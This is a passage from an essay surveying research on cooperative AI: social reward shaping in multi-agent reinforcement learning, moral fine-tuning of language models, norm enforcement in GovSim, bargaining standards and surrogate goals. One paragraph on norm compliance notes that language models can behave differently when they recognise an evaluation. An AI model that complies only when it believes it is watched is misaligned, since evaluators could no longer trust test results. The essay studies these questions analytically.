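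Guilt worked best in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. Envy worked best in Harvest, where a single envious agent could keep the other four from overeating by fining them, but the fines took a huge amount of the group's reward.

Hughes and colleagues point out that their method doesn't require agents to model one another's behaviour. The guilty agents didn't seem to need much foresight either. Guilt stopped helping when the researchers delayed the signal, which suggests that it worked by penalising selfish behaviour immediately, so agents didn't have to learn that eating apples now leads to a shortage much later. Here the disposition partly replaced a skill, which is good evidence for the premise that training a disposition need not teach much competence.

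Envy is less reassuring. An envious agent learned to enforce restraint by fining others, which is a form of coercion. In a separate two-player test, one player could press a button that destroyed the uneaten apples of a better-off player in another room. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. This is spite by the definition Macé and colleagues use, and it came from a method for promoting cooperation.

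Hughes and colleagues call the guilty agents "quite exploitable", because guilt sustained cooperation only when the whole group had it. But the formula shows that a guilty agent need not be exploitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 2 points ahead and is worth 1.5 − 2β, so guilt makes cooperation better when β is above 0.25. Cooperating with a defector puts the agent behind, where guilt has no effect, so the agent defects if it expects its partner to defect. It avoids being cheated, but unlike an agent with *a* = 0.5, it has to predict its partner's move.

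### What altruists do to one another

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) tested whether a population does best when everybody cares about everybody else. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup and a variant of Harvest. Each agent had a target for how reward should be divided, expressed as an angle θ. At 0° the agent gets all the reward, at 45° the others get as much on average as the agent does, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent's value was its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the difference between the target angle and the actual one.

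The researchers trained some populations in which all agents had the same target and others in which the targets varied around an average. They measured total reward and an equality index that runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

| Population | Harvest variant: total reward | Harvest variant: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
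| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All prosocial (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents got most of it. McKee and colleagues attribute this to altruists needing somebody to receive what they produce. Most agents did the selfless work, while a minority specialised in collecting the apples, against their own preferences. The prosocial populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, possibly because the angle measures only how rewards are shared. A group in which everybody earns equally little meets a 45° target as well as a rich group does.

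Mixed populations scored higher on equality and, in Cleanup, on total reward. The figures vary considerably between runs, and each game had only four populations of each uniform type, so the ranking matters more than the exact numbers.

A closer look at one successful mixed population per game showed that the more prosocial agents left the last apple in a patch more often and kept farther away from other agents, so that a crowd didn't strip a patch bare. In Cleanup they removed more waste and tended to head for the river while apples were still in view. The agents learned these skills because their reward made them worthwhile, but knowing when to clean a river is of little use to an exploiter.

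A supplementary test in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) comes closest to the formula at the start of this section. It rewarded each agent with its own reward plus a weight times the sum of the others' rewards. The best weight in both games was 0.85, and the groups earned more than selfish ones. The rewards were again extremely unequal. In Cleanup, the researchers found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero. Some agents worked for nothing, although nobody in the group was trying to exploit them. The formula does not penalise this, because it counts a neighbour's point as 85 per cent of an agent's own. If the agents belonged to different people, some owners would have good reason to complain.

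### Rewarding influence

In their main experiments, Jaques and colleagues used another kind of social reward, which an agent earned by influencing what other agents did. After each move, the agent considered other moves it could have made and estimated how likely each would have been to change its neighbour's next action. The more its actual move shifted the probabilities of the neighbour's actions, the larger the reward.

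The method needs an estimate of how the neighbour would have reacted. In the first experiment, the influencer got this directly from the neighbour's network, which is possible only if one developer controls both agents. In the third experiment, each agent instead used a "Model of Other Agents", a second set of network layers trained to predict every other agent's next action. Jaques and colleagues say that learning this requires implicitly modelling other agents' internal states. So the third experiment trains an explicit model of others, even though the bonus changes only the agent's preferences.

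They report these total rewards, with the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues for comparison:

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, using others' networks | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, using a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

The version with a learned model did best in Cleanup but did worse than inequity aversion in Harvest. Agents that learned to predict others but got no influence bonus also did better than ordinary selfish agents, so some of the gain came from skill at prediction rather than the change in motive.

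A preference for influence isn't prosocial, because the bonus has no term for anybody's welfare. In one demonstration, an agent could free another from a box. Influence-seeking agents did so in 88 per cent of runs, and selfish ones in 0 per cent. This looked like kindness, but a freed agent is easier to influence than a trapped one. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others uncooperatively, and note that the bonus is roughly a reward for power over other agents' actions.

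Jaques and colleagues give much the same partial answer for influence through messages as Dafoe and colleagues give for cheap talk: listeners can ignore unhelpful messages, so a speaker gains influence only by being informative. Listeners that were influenced more tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues note that this argument may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, since a liar loses influence only if the listener has time to discover the lie.

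This method is the least attractive of the three for avoiding making agents better at exploitation, because it rewards them for affecting others and, in its most realistic form, also trains them to predict others. A developer could probably delete the predicting layers after training, since the agent uses them to calculate its bonus, not to choose its moves. But the predicting layers would still have shaped the layer they share with the rest of the network.

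### Moral rewards for language models

Language models already contain a great deal of information about people before they play a game, so researchers can try to change the models' preferences without teaching them to play from scratch. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to fine-tune Gemma2-2b, a small open model from Google. They compared a reward equal to the model's own payoff with two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the formula above with *a* = 1. The deontological reward penalised the model for breaking a rule against defecting on a partner that had just cooperated.

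Some of the moral strategies the models learned carried over to other matrix games, which are games defined by a table of payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on training moral reasoning, questions whether this transfer is strong evidence of generalisation, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

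A model that has only learned a habit of picking the cooperative-looking option would behave well in many matrix games. An experimenter could test whether the model also gives weight to its partner's welfare by raising what it loses by cooperating from 0.5 to 2, while leaving the partner's gain at 1.5. A model that maximises the sum of payoffs should then stop cooperating, whereas one acting from habit would continue.

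A successor study replaced trial and error with worked examples. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. They calculated the best choices for a purely self-interested agent and for one with moral preferences, then trained a separate version of the model on each set of answers. Both calculations assumed the same fixed beliefs about partners. The researchers therefore made the predictions about partners before training, and the model had to learn only the resulting choices.

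Their moral agent follows an economic theory in which an agent gives a weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted as it does. With the payoffs of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth 1.5(1 − κ), because both players get 0 if both defect, while cooperating is worth 1. Cooperating is better once κ exceeds one third, whether the partner cooperates or defects. The threshold is the same as the one for *a*, but this agent considers only its own payoff.

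Both projects trained models on their choices, which *MoralReason* criticises because it leaves the reasoning behind those choices hard to interpret. Both also share the weakness of unconditional kindness. An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs gets 1 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for defecting back, so it keeps cooperating. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), summarising earlier studies, says ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

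### Does helping require knowing what others want?

In nearly all of this work, researchers gave the agents the other players' payoffs. Matrix games list them in a table, and Hughes and colleagues let every agent see a running total of every other agent's reward. Outside a game, an agent that wants to help has to work out what would help. The obvious objection is that a prosocial preference is useless without this skill, which also makes exploitation possible.

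Suppose an agent with *a* = 0.5 can give up 2 to do a favour that is worth 6 to its partner if the partner wants it and nothing otherwise. The favour is worthwhile when 0.5 × 6 × *q* is more than 2, where *q* is the probability that the partner wants it, so the agent needs to be more than two thirds sure. If it is only 50 per cent sure, it does nothing. If it could find out first, it would do the favour half the time and gain 0.5 on average by its own objective. A selfish agent that couldn't charge for the favour would gain nothing from the same information. So in realistic settings, reinforcement learning on a prosocial reward will tend to strengthen whatever helps the agent work out what its partner wants, and the same abilities would be just as useful to a salesman trying to find out how much a customer values something.

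*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (2024) suggests that a language model that can infer others' beliefs, desires and feelings may make moral judgements more as people do, because people consider these states when they assign blame or resolve a dilemma. Such a model could also recognise that a user has harmful intentions and refuse to help. Jaques and colleagues suggest building a form of empathy by having agents simulate how their actions affect another agent's prospects. If these suggestions are right, developers who want considerate agents have a reason to deliberately improve their ability to model others.

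The objection is strong against the claim that prosocial training teaches nothing, but weaker against the claim that it teaches little. Much considerate behaviour requires only crude knowledge of the people affected. An agent can leave apples in a patch or refrain from overcharging without knowing anyone's particular tastes, because nearly everybody prefers more apples and lower prices. Avoiding harm generally takes less insight than choosing a good present. And if a model can already predict people well, a prosocial preference may mostly change what it uses that ability for. Agents that start out poor at predicting people, such as the small networks in the video games, gain the most reward from improving.

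An agent could also ask its partner what it wants. This works well between friends, but a selfish partner has a strong incentive to exaggerate its needs to an agent known to be generous. In the example, a partner that would get only 1 from the favour can claim 6, and the agent then gives up 2 to provide a benefit that counts for only 0.5 in its own objective. To avoid this, the agent has to judge whether the partner is telling the truth, a subtler skill than knowing what people usually like, and one more useful to a swindler.

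Developers can minimize this modelling by training agents on games with stated payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues did, but the agents then get no practice at helping anyone whose payoffs aren't stated.

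## Norm-following

Norm-following means keeping to a group's rule of conduct even when breaking it would benefit the agent. It seems to be the disposition that requires the least skill at modelling others. An agent with a prosocial preference has to know, at least roughly, how its actions affect others, but an agent following a norm may not need to. For example, a driver who keeps to the left helps everyone on the road without knowing where any of them are going.

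### Knowing a rule, keeping it and fearing the fine

Tilli's list for the Cooperative AI Foundation separates normative competence from normative compliance. She adds that it may be important to distinguish agents that comply strategically, to avoid the consequences of a transgression, from those that comply without this calculation. Strategic compliance looks like a disposition to follow norms, but the agent is using skill to serve its own interests.

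Suppose three agents each run a fishing boat on the same lake. The lake's users have agreed on a limit of 10 tons a month per boat and fine anyone who lands more. All three agents know the rule and land 10 tons. The *Heron* has buyers for only 10. The *Tern* could sell 20 but lands 10 because that is the limit. The *Gull* could also sell 20, but the fine would cost more than the extra fish would earn. In a bad year, the users lower the limit to 8 tons for a month when the harbour scales are broken and nobody can check the catches. The *Heron* still lands 10 tons and the *Gull* lands 20, but the *Tern* lands 8, because only its agent was disposed to comply with the limit.

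Most agents probably have mixed motives. If *G* is the gain from breaking a norm, *p* the probability that the group notices, *F* the punishment and *c* the agent's own reluctance to break the norm, the agent complies when

*G* < *c* + *pF*

With a gain of 10, a fine of 40 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is 20 and every agent complies, whatever its *c*. If the chance of detection falls to 20 per cent, the expected fine is 8 and only agents with *c* above 2 comply. *Punish and Voice*, a study of punishment in a public-good game, similarly models people's compliance as depending on both the salience of the norm and instrumental calculation. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring how intrinsic a motive is by how little compliance changes with outside rewards, which is much the same as the incentive test for dispositions.

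To measure *c*, an evaluator has to convince the agent that nobody is watching. Tilli cites evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. An instrumental complier will pass a test it recognises, so the better it is at telling when somebody is watching, the more trustworthy it will look.

### Learning which acts bring punishment

Developers can't give an agent a complete list of norms. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) points out that many norms are largely invisible to the people who follow them, so agents will often have to learn them from how a group behaves. The paper also introduced the idea of "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but may still help a group by giving its members more chances to see whether it enforces its rules.

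Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this idea with reinforcement learning in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took 100 steps to act, after which the poisoned agent earned only 1 point per berry. Agents could also fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

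In one version of the game, the environment marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry by changing that agent's colour as the others saw it. An agent that hit a marked target received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The agents first learned not to fire at unmarked targets, then became better at hitting marked ones, and then learned to avoid the berry. In a version without the taboo, they never learned to avoid the berry because the harm came too long after they ate it.

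As with guilt in Cleanup, an immediate penalty made foresight unnecessary. Köster and colleagues compare the taboo to some Latin American groups' custom of adding ash when cooking maize. People who do this generally can't explain why, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease that can kill.

A third version added a silly rule, a taboo on one harmless berry. Although twice as many kinds of berry were now forbidden, agents eventually ate fewer forbidden berries and avoided the poison better. Köster and colleagues think the extra violations gave them more practice at punishing. The group's total reward was higher only in the middle of training, because punishing harmless behaviour is wasteful.

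An agent only had to predict which colours of berry led to a loss and which agents it would gain points by hitting. A harmless forbidden berry was worth at most 4 points and a punished agent lost 35, so eating one lowered an agent's expected score if the chance of punishment exceeded about 11 per cent. The agent didn't need to understand what other agents believed or planned, or even what a rule is.

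Köster and colleagues supplied the rules themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let norms emerge from the agents' own behaviour. Their method works as follows:

1. Whenever one agent has another within range of its beam, all agents receive a record of what it saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
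2. Each agent uses these records to train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. From a single image, the classifier estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent in view.
3. An agent earns a bonus for firing when its classifier puts that probability at 50 per cent or more. It pays a penalty, twice as large in the main experiments, for firing otherwise.
4. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it for another 25. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore teaches agents to avoid whatever the group punishes.
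5. The researchers stop training the classifier after a fixed time. When they let it continue, the group's reward rose early and then fell quickly, possibly because the classifier forgot how to judge acts that had become rare.

They tried this in two games that reward a group for settling on one kind of work. In a berry-planting game, berries come in three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier converged more strongly on one colour than groups of ordinary learners and earned more, even after subtracting the reward they lost through punishments. They also earned more in a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one.

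The classifier predicts only which behaviour will bring punishment, not the punishers' beliefs or plans. It needs less information than the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues, which saw running totals of everyone's rewards. Vinitsky and colleagues count this as an advantage because companies may want to keep their agents' rewards private, and people have no numerical reward to share.

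However, neither Köster and colleagues nor Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a preference for obeying rules. Vinitsky and colleagues added a preference only for punishing as the group did. In both experiments, agents complied to avoid punishment, like the *Gull*. A trained network might keep avoiding forbidden berries for a while after punishment ended, but its reward would not maintain the habit.

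### What if everybody did that?

Language models have read about norms before they meet a particular group, so a reminder may be enough. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a reminder in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In the fishing version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the maximum, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. Five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake every month, or 120 tons each over a year. If they empty it in the first month, they get 20 tons each. Two other versions, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

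Most of the 15 models failed quickly. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues then tried universalisation, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups lasted 4 months longer, each agent gained 29 more units, and efficiency (the catch as a share of the sustainable maximum) rose by 24 percentage points. These averages exclude two cases that already lasted the full year, and Claude 3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again.

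The averages combine models with very different results. The table gives the mean number of months survived, without and with the sentence, for some of the models Piatti and colleagues tested.

| Model | Lake | Pasture | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
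| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

The sentence may have helped the models by doing a calculation for them, rather than by making them more willing to restrain themselves. It states what would happen if everybody overfished, including the sustainable limit, and includes no instruction about what the models ought to do. Piatti and colleagues themselves attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of greedy choices.

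In the lake, GPT-4o's groups already survived all 12 months without the sentence, but each agent caught only about 71 tons over the year, or 6 a month. With the sentence, each caught 117 tons, or nearly 10 a month. Greater restraint would not have made the agents catch more. They had been fishing too cautiously because they didn't know the limit, which the sentence stated.

Replications support this. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which tested only the fishing scenario with three runs per model, found that the sentence increased GPT-4o-mini's survival from 1 month to 12. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months with or without it. van Erven et al. (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, compared universalisation prompts at several levels of abstraction. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped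 better with implicit ones. The sentence therefore seems to help most when a model can use the limit but can't yet work it out itself. More recent work with GovSim, such as *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), has turned to institutions.

An agent that knows the limit still has an incentive to exceed it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the others take 10 each. The 40 tons left become 80, and the group can restore the lake by catching only 6 tons each the next month. Over the two months, the greedy agent comes out 6 tons ahead, while each of the others loses 4. A selfish agent that expected the others to repair the damage would therefore overfish. When given the sentence, the better models almost never overfished. They may already have been willing to restrain themselves, or they may have treated the number in their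 instructions as the answer.

An experimenter could test whether models merely copy the limit they are given by stating a false one of 15 tons, which would halve a full lake in a month if they followed it. To test for a disposition to cooperate, the experimenter could state the true limit and then offer one agent a chance to overfish at the others' expense.

One result fits the missing-calculation explanation less well. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the game so that housemates had to remove accumulating rubbish instead of sharing fish. The mathematics stayed the same and nobody told the models the limit, but most models that had destroyed the lake kept the house livable for 12 months. The agents sometimes discussed taking turns, as people do with chores, but never did so when fishing. A familiar norm may have made the calculation unnecessary. A more mundane possibility is that some models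 tend to choose large numbers, which leads them to take too many fish but also to remove enough rubbish.

### How little modelling is enough

Psychology offers some support for the claim that norm-following needs the least modelling of others. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that early compliance and enforcement in children depend on general-purpose processes. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so they may, without thinking about rules, be friendlier to someone who behaves as usual. A reply, *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, asks whether conformity through social learning would then make fruit flies normative creatures, since female flies copy one another's choice of mates. If anything, this objection supports the claim, because a behaviour that flies are capable of requires very little theory of mind. A language model that contributed a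 fixed equal share to a common pot, whatever the others did, would need even less.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* summarises another view, associated with the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, that people follow a social norm only if others who matter to them follow or approve of it. An agent that follows norms this way has to keep track of others, but it could do so without a theory of mind, by counting how often they comply and complain. The classifier of Vinitsky and colleagues does roughly this.

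GovSim provides weak evidence that agents sometimes need to model others as well as follow norms. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate reasoning tests and compared the scores with how long its groups survived. Scores for calculating the sustainable limit when told to assume that everybody takes the same amount accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in survival time. Scores for calculating it after forming a belief about what others would take accounted for 82 per cent. Better models do better on both tests, so the small difference can't show that modelling others has an effect of its own.

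The reinforcement learning experiments also made modelling other agents less useful than it would be elsewhere, because in both experiments an agent's colour showed others what it had recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face. When misconduct leaves a visible mark, an agent gains little from working out who is watching. Most lies and broken promises leave no such mark, which gives an agent that complies only to avoid punishment a strong incentive to learn what others can see and what they will believe, and these skills would also help it cheat.

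So the claim is plausible for agents that follow a clear rule for its own sake, but much less plausible for agents that learn to comply through punishment in an environment where they can hide things.

### Unclear, conflicting and harmful norms

An agent needs little insight to follow a rule it understands, but it may need a lot to work out what the rule requires. Vinitsky and colleagues assume that everyone knows which acts are punishments, but they note that on real roads a driver may honk to rebuke somebody or to warn of danger, and the listener has to work out which was meant. Norms can also conflict. When an agent is selling a house with a damp cellar, loyalty to its client may favour silence while honesty favours disclosure. Two parties may also have different norms of fairness that support different prices.

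A system that has learned only from past punishments has difficulty with new cases. Piatti and colleagues suggest testing what happens when one agent will suffer serious harm unless it takes more than the norm allows. A rigid group would let that agent suffer, while a group that makes exceptions has to tell real need from pretended need, as a generous agent does.

Agents may also learn a bad norm as easily as a good one. In the planting game, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green, because chance early patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves. Köster and colleagues' agents couldn't tell from the punishments which taboo was useful and which was silly. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a related problem with training on text that illustrates a society's norms, such as children's stories. The stories may preserve norms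 that people have since abandoned, and the robots may then help those norms persist. Developers can avoid some of this by choosing the norms themselves and writing them into the training documents. The agent then has less to discover about a group, though it still has to interpret the text.

### Who does the punishing

A norm that nobody enforces may break down when someone ignores it. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to make money and not to care about the resource's future. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average gain fell from 66 to 35. In one successful run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

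Talk was almost the only means of enforcement in GovSim. Piatti and colleagues classified the conversations of the more successful models as 54 per cent negotiation, 45 per cent information and about 1 per cent excuses and punishment. In a mixed group studied by Curvo and colleagues, a GPT-4o-mini agent that caught 20 tons of fish in the first month agreed to 10 after a DeepSeek-V3 agent explained the danger. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents could restrain one GPT-4o-mini agent for the whole year, but when two were grouped with three GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, before anyone had spoken. Curvo and colleagues acknowledge that the same capacity for influence could be misused.

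Enforcing norms by force raises the problem more directly. In the berry game with taboos, an agent lost 20 points for every shot and gained 35 if the target was guilty, so on average it profited from firing whenever the target was more than 57 per cent likely to be guilty. It could therefore gain points overall even if more than four in ten of its victims were innocent. A correct punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points, and a mistaken one lowered it by 55. Vinitsky and colleagues found that firing stayed about the same in one of their games and increased in the other, so their agents became better at using force without using less of it. Agents in these games could also fire just to drive rivals away from food.

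To punish well, an agent also needs to know the local rules about punishment. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes "metanorms", informal rules about how to enforce other rules, which vary substantially between societies. An agent that learned to punish queue-jumpers in one society may therefore be too harsh in another.

Developers could train agents to follow norms and leave punishment to people or to the platform where the agents meet. This would avoid much of the training in coercion. However, it would protect compliant agents only where people or the platform can detect violations. Elsewhere, the agents would need some way to respond to partners who break the rules.

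## Willingness to compromise

Agents that care about each other and follow norms can still fail to agree, because they may disagree about which agreement would be fair. Suppose agents for two towns have to choose a site for a shared fire station. Site A is next to the first town, and Site B is halfway between the towns but on a poor road. If the agents can't agree, nobody builds the station.

| | First town | Second town | Sum | Product |
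|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Site B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 5.25 |

An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs chooses A, and one that wants equal payoffs chooses B. Another standard is the Nash product, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It multiplies the parties' gains over what they would get with no agreement, so a deal that leaves one side with almost nothing scores badly. If the agents can only pick a site, A has the higher Nash product, at 5 compared with 4 for B. If they can also use a lottery, the product is highest with a two-thirds chance of A, which gives average payoffs of 4 and 1.33 and a product of 5.33.

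Suppose the first town trained its agent on the sum of payoffs, as Tennant and colleagues did with their utilitarian model, and the second trained its agent to dislike inequality, as Hughes and colleagues did. Neither agent is selfish, but if each insists on its own standard, both towns get nothing. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would be better for both towns, although neither agent considers it the best outcome. If both agents had instead put the same weight *a* on the other town's payoff, they would have agreed on A whenever *a* exceeded one third. The second town's agent would have valued A at 1 + 5*a* and B at 2 + 2*a*.

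Side payments can sometimes remove the disagreement. If the payoffs are money, the towns can choose site A and have the first town pay the second 2. Each town then gets 3, which satisfies all three standards. But many benefits, such as a fast response to a fire, can't be transferred this way.

### When agents follow different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when separately trained agents meet. It uses the term "normative disagreement" for a difference over how to choose among mutually beneficial outcomes.

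The experiments used four repeated games. Two of them, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a player gains 1 for any coin it picks up but loses 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of its colour. The other two games are bargaining problems. In the first, the players choose between outcomes worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), and get nothing if their choices don't match. The second is a version of the Coin Game in which the players can collect some coins only together, and one player benefits more from these than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins alone, so the worse-off player can catch up if its partner lets it.

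In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, agents from separate runs did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had learned the same standard, and much worse if they had learned different ones. In the bargaining version of the Coin Game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it.

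Stastny and colleagues then built agents with norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only when the partner's behaviour looks like real defection. The table gives scores for the bargaining version of the Coin Game, where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

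| First player accepts | Second player accepts the sum only | Second player accepts equality only | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

("Equality" here means the sum of rewards minus a penalty for inequality.) When the two inflexible agents clashed, making just one of them flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one it was. The players that scored 0.92 also held different standards. They probably did better than the pairing that scored 0.12 because each held the standard that favoured its partner, whereas in the lower-scoring pairing each held the one that favoured itself. If so, differences of principle do the most harm when they coincide with differences of interest.

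The flexibility in this experiment came from a list and a hand-written rule for switching, so adding it required no extra training in persuasion or prediction. However, Stastny and colleagues assumed that each agent knew its partner's rewards exactly, which made it much easier to tell whether the partner was defecting or following a different standard.

### Flexible agents reward stubborn ones

An agent that accepts either standard ends up with its partner's whenever the partner accepts only one. Suppose each town can deploy an agent that insists on its preferred site or one that is flexible, and that two flexible agents toss a coin:

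| | Second town insists on B | Second town is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First town insists on A | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| First town is flexible | 2, 2 | 3.5, 1.5 |

Each town prefers to insist if the other is flexible, and to be flexible if the other insists. If neither knows what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which the first town insists a third of the time and the second insists three sevenths of the time. They then fail to agree one time in seven, and their average payoffs are 2.86 and 1.33.

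Stastny and colleagues show that this problem is general. If following a standard is an equilibrium for two agents that share it, an agent that meets a partner with a different standard can get at most the smaller of its payoffs under the two standards. In the towns' case, the limit is 2 for one and 1 for the other. An agent designed to do better than this against many kinds of partner is no longer in equilibrium, so some partner can exploit it. They describe this as a trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability.

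A flexible agent can be exploited, but less severely than the unconditional altruist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The second town gets 1 by giving in to a stubborn partner and 0 by refusing, so it still does better by being flexible. The greater harm comes later, if towns notice that stubborn agents get better deals and they all deploy one.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Compromise changes what each side demands. Another approach leaves the demands alone and reduces the harm when they clash. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, which does this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. The parties can therefore know that the change won't make them worse off without predicting the result of the bargaining.

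In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can send the army to demand the desert, or hold back and only defend existing territory. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets -3. If only one does, its country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1.

The countries could agree to instruct their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war worth −3. The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so under the old instructions the countries would go to war one time in 16.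 Avoiding those wars raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, or its neighbour could send an army against it while it is undefended.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Human representatives might violate the second assumption by making bolder demands once they know war can't follow.

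A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the market. Bob can give his agent an additional goal, so that it cares as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

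Researchers tried to give language models surrogate goals and tested them on 101 scenarios that paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly surrogate one. A simple prompt did much worse than two other methods. One was fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. The other used three separate prompts to decide whether the message contained a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and answer the translation without any mention of surrogate goals. The two methods matched the model's ordinary responses about equally well, but the three-step method had the fewest side effects. Fine-tuning and simple prompting had strong undesirable effects on some of the other tests.

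In its basic form, the three-step method doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't make the model better at making threats or anything else. This makes it one of the clearest examples of changing how an agent bargains without teaching it a skill, although it only works if the model can already recognise a threat.

Opportunities for safe Pareto improvements may be fairly common if agents can make the right commitments. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting players commit to side payments substantially increased how often an improvement existed and how much the players gained from it. However, side payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to adopt, and random games may not resemble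 real negotiations.

### When agents would accept one

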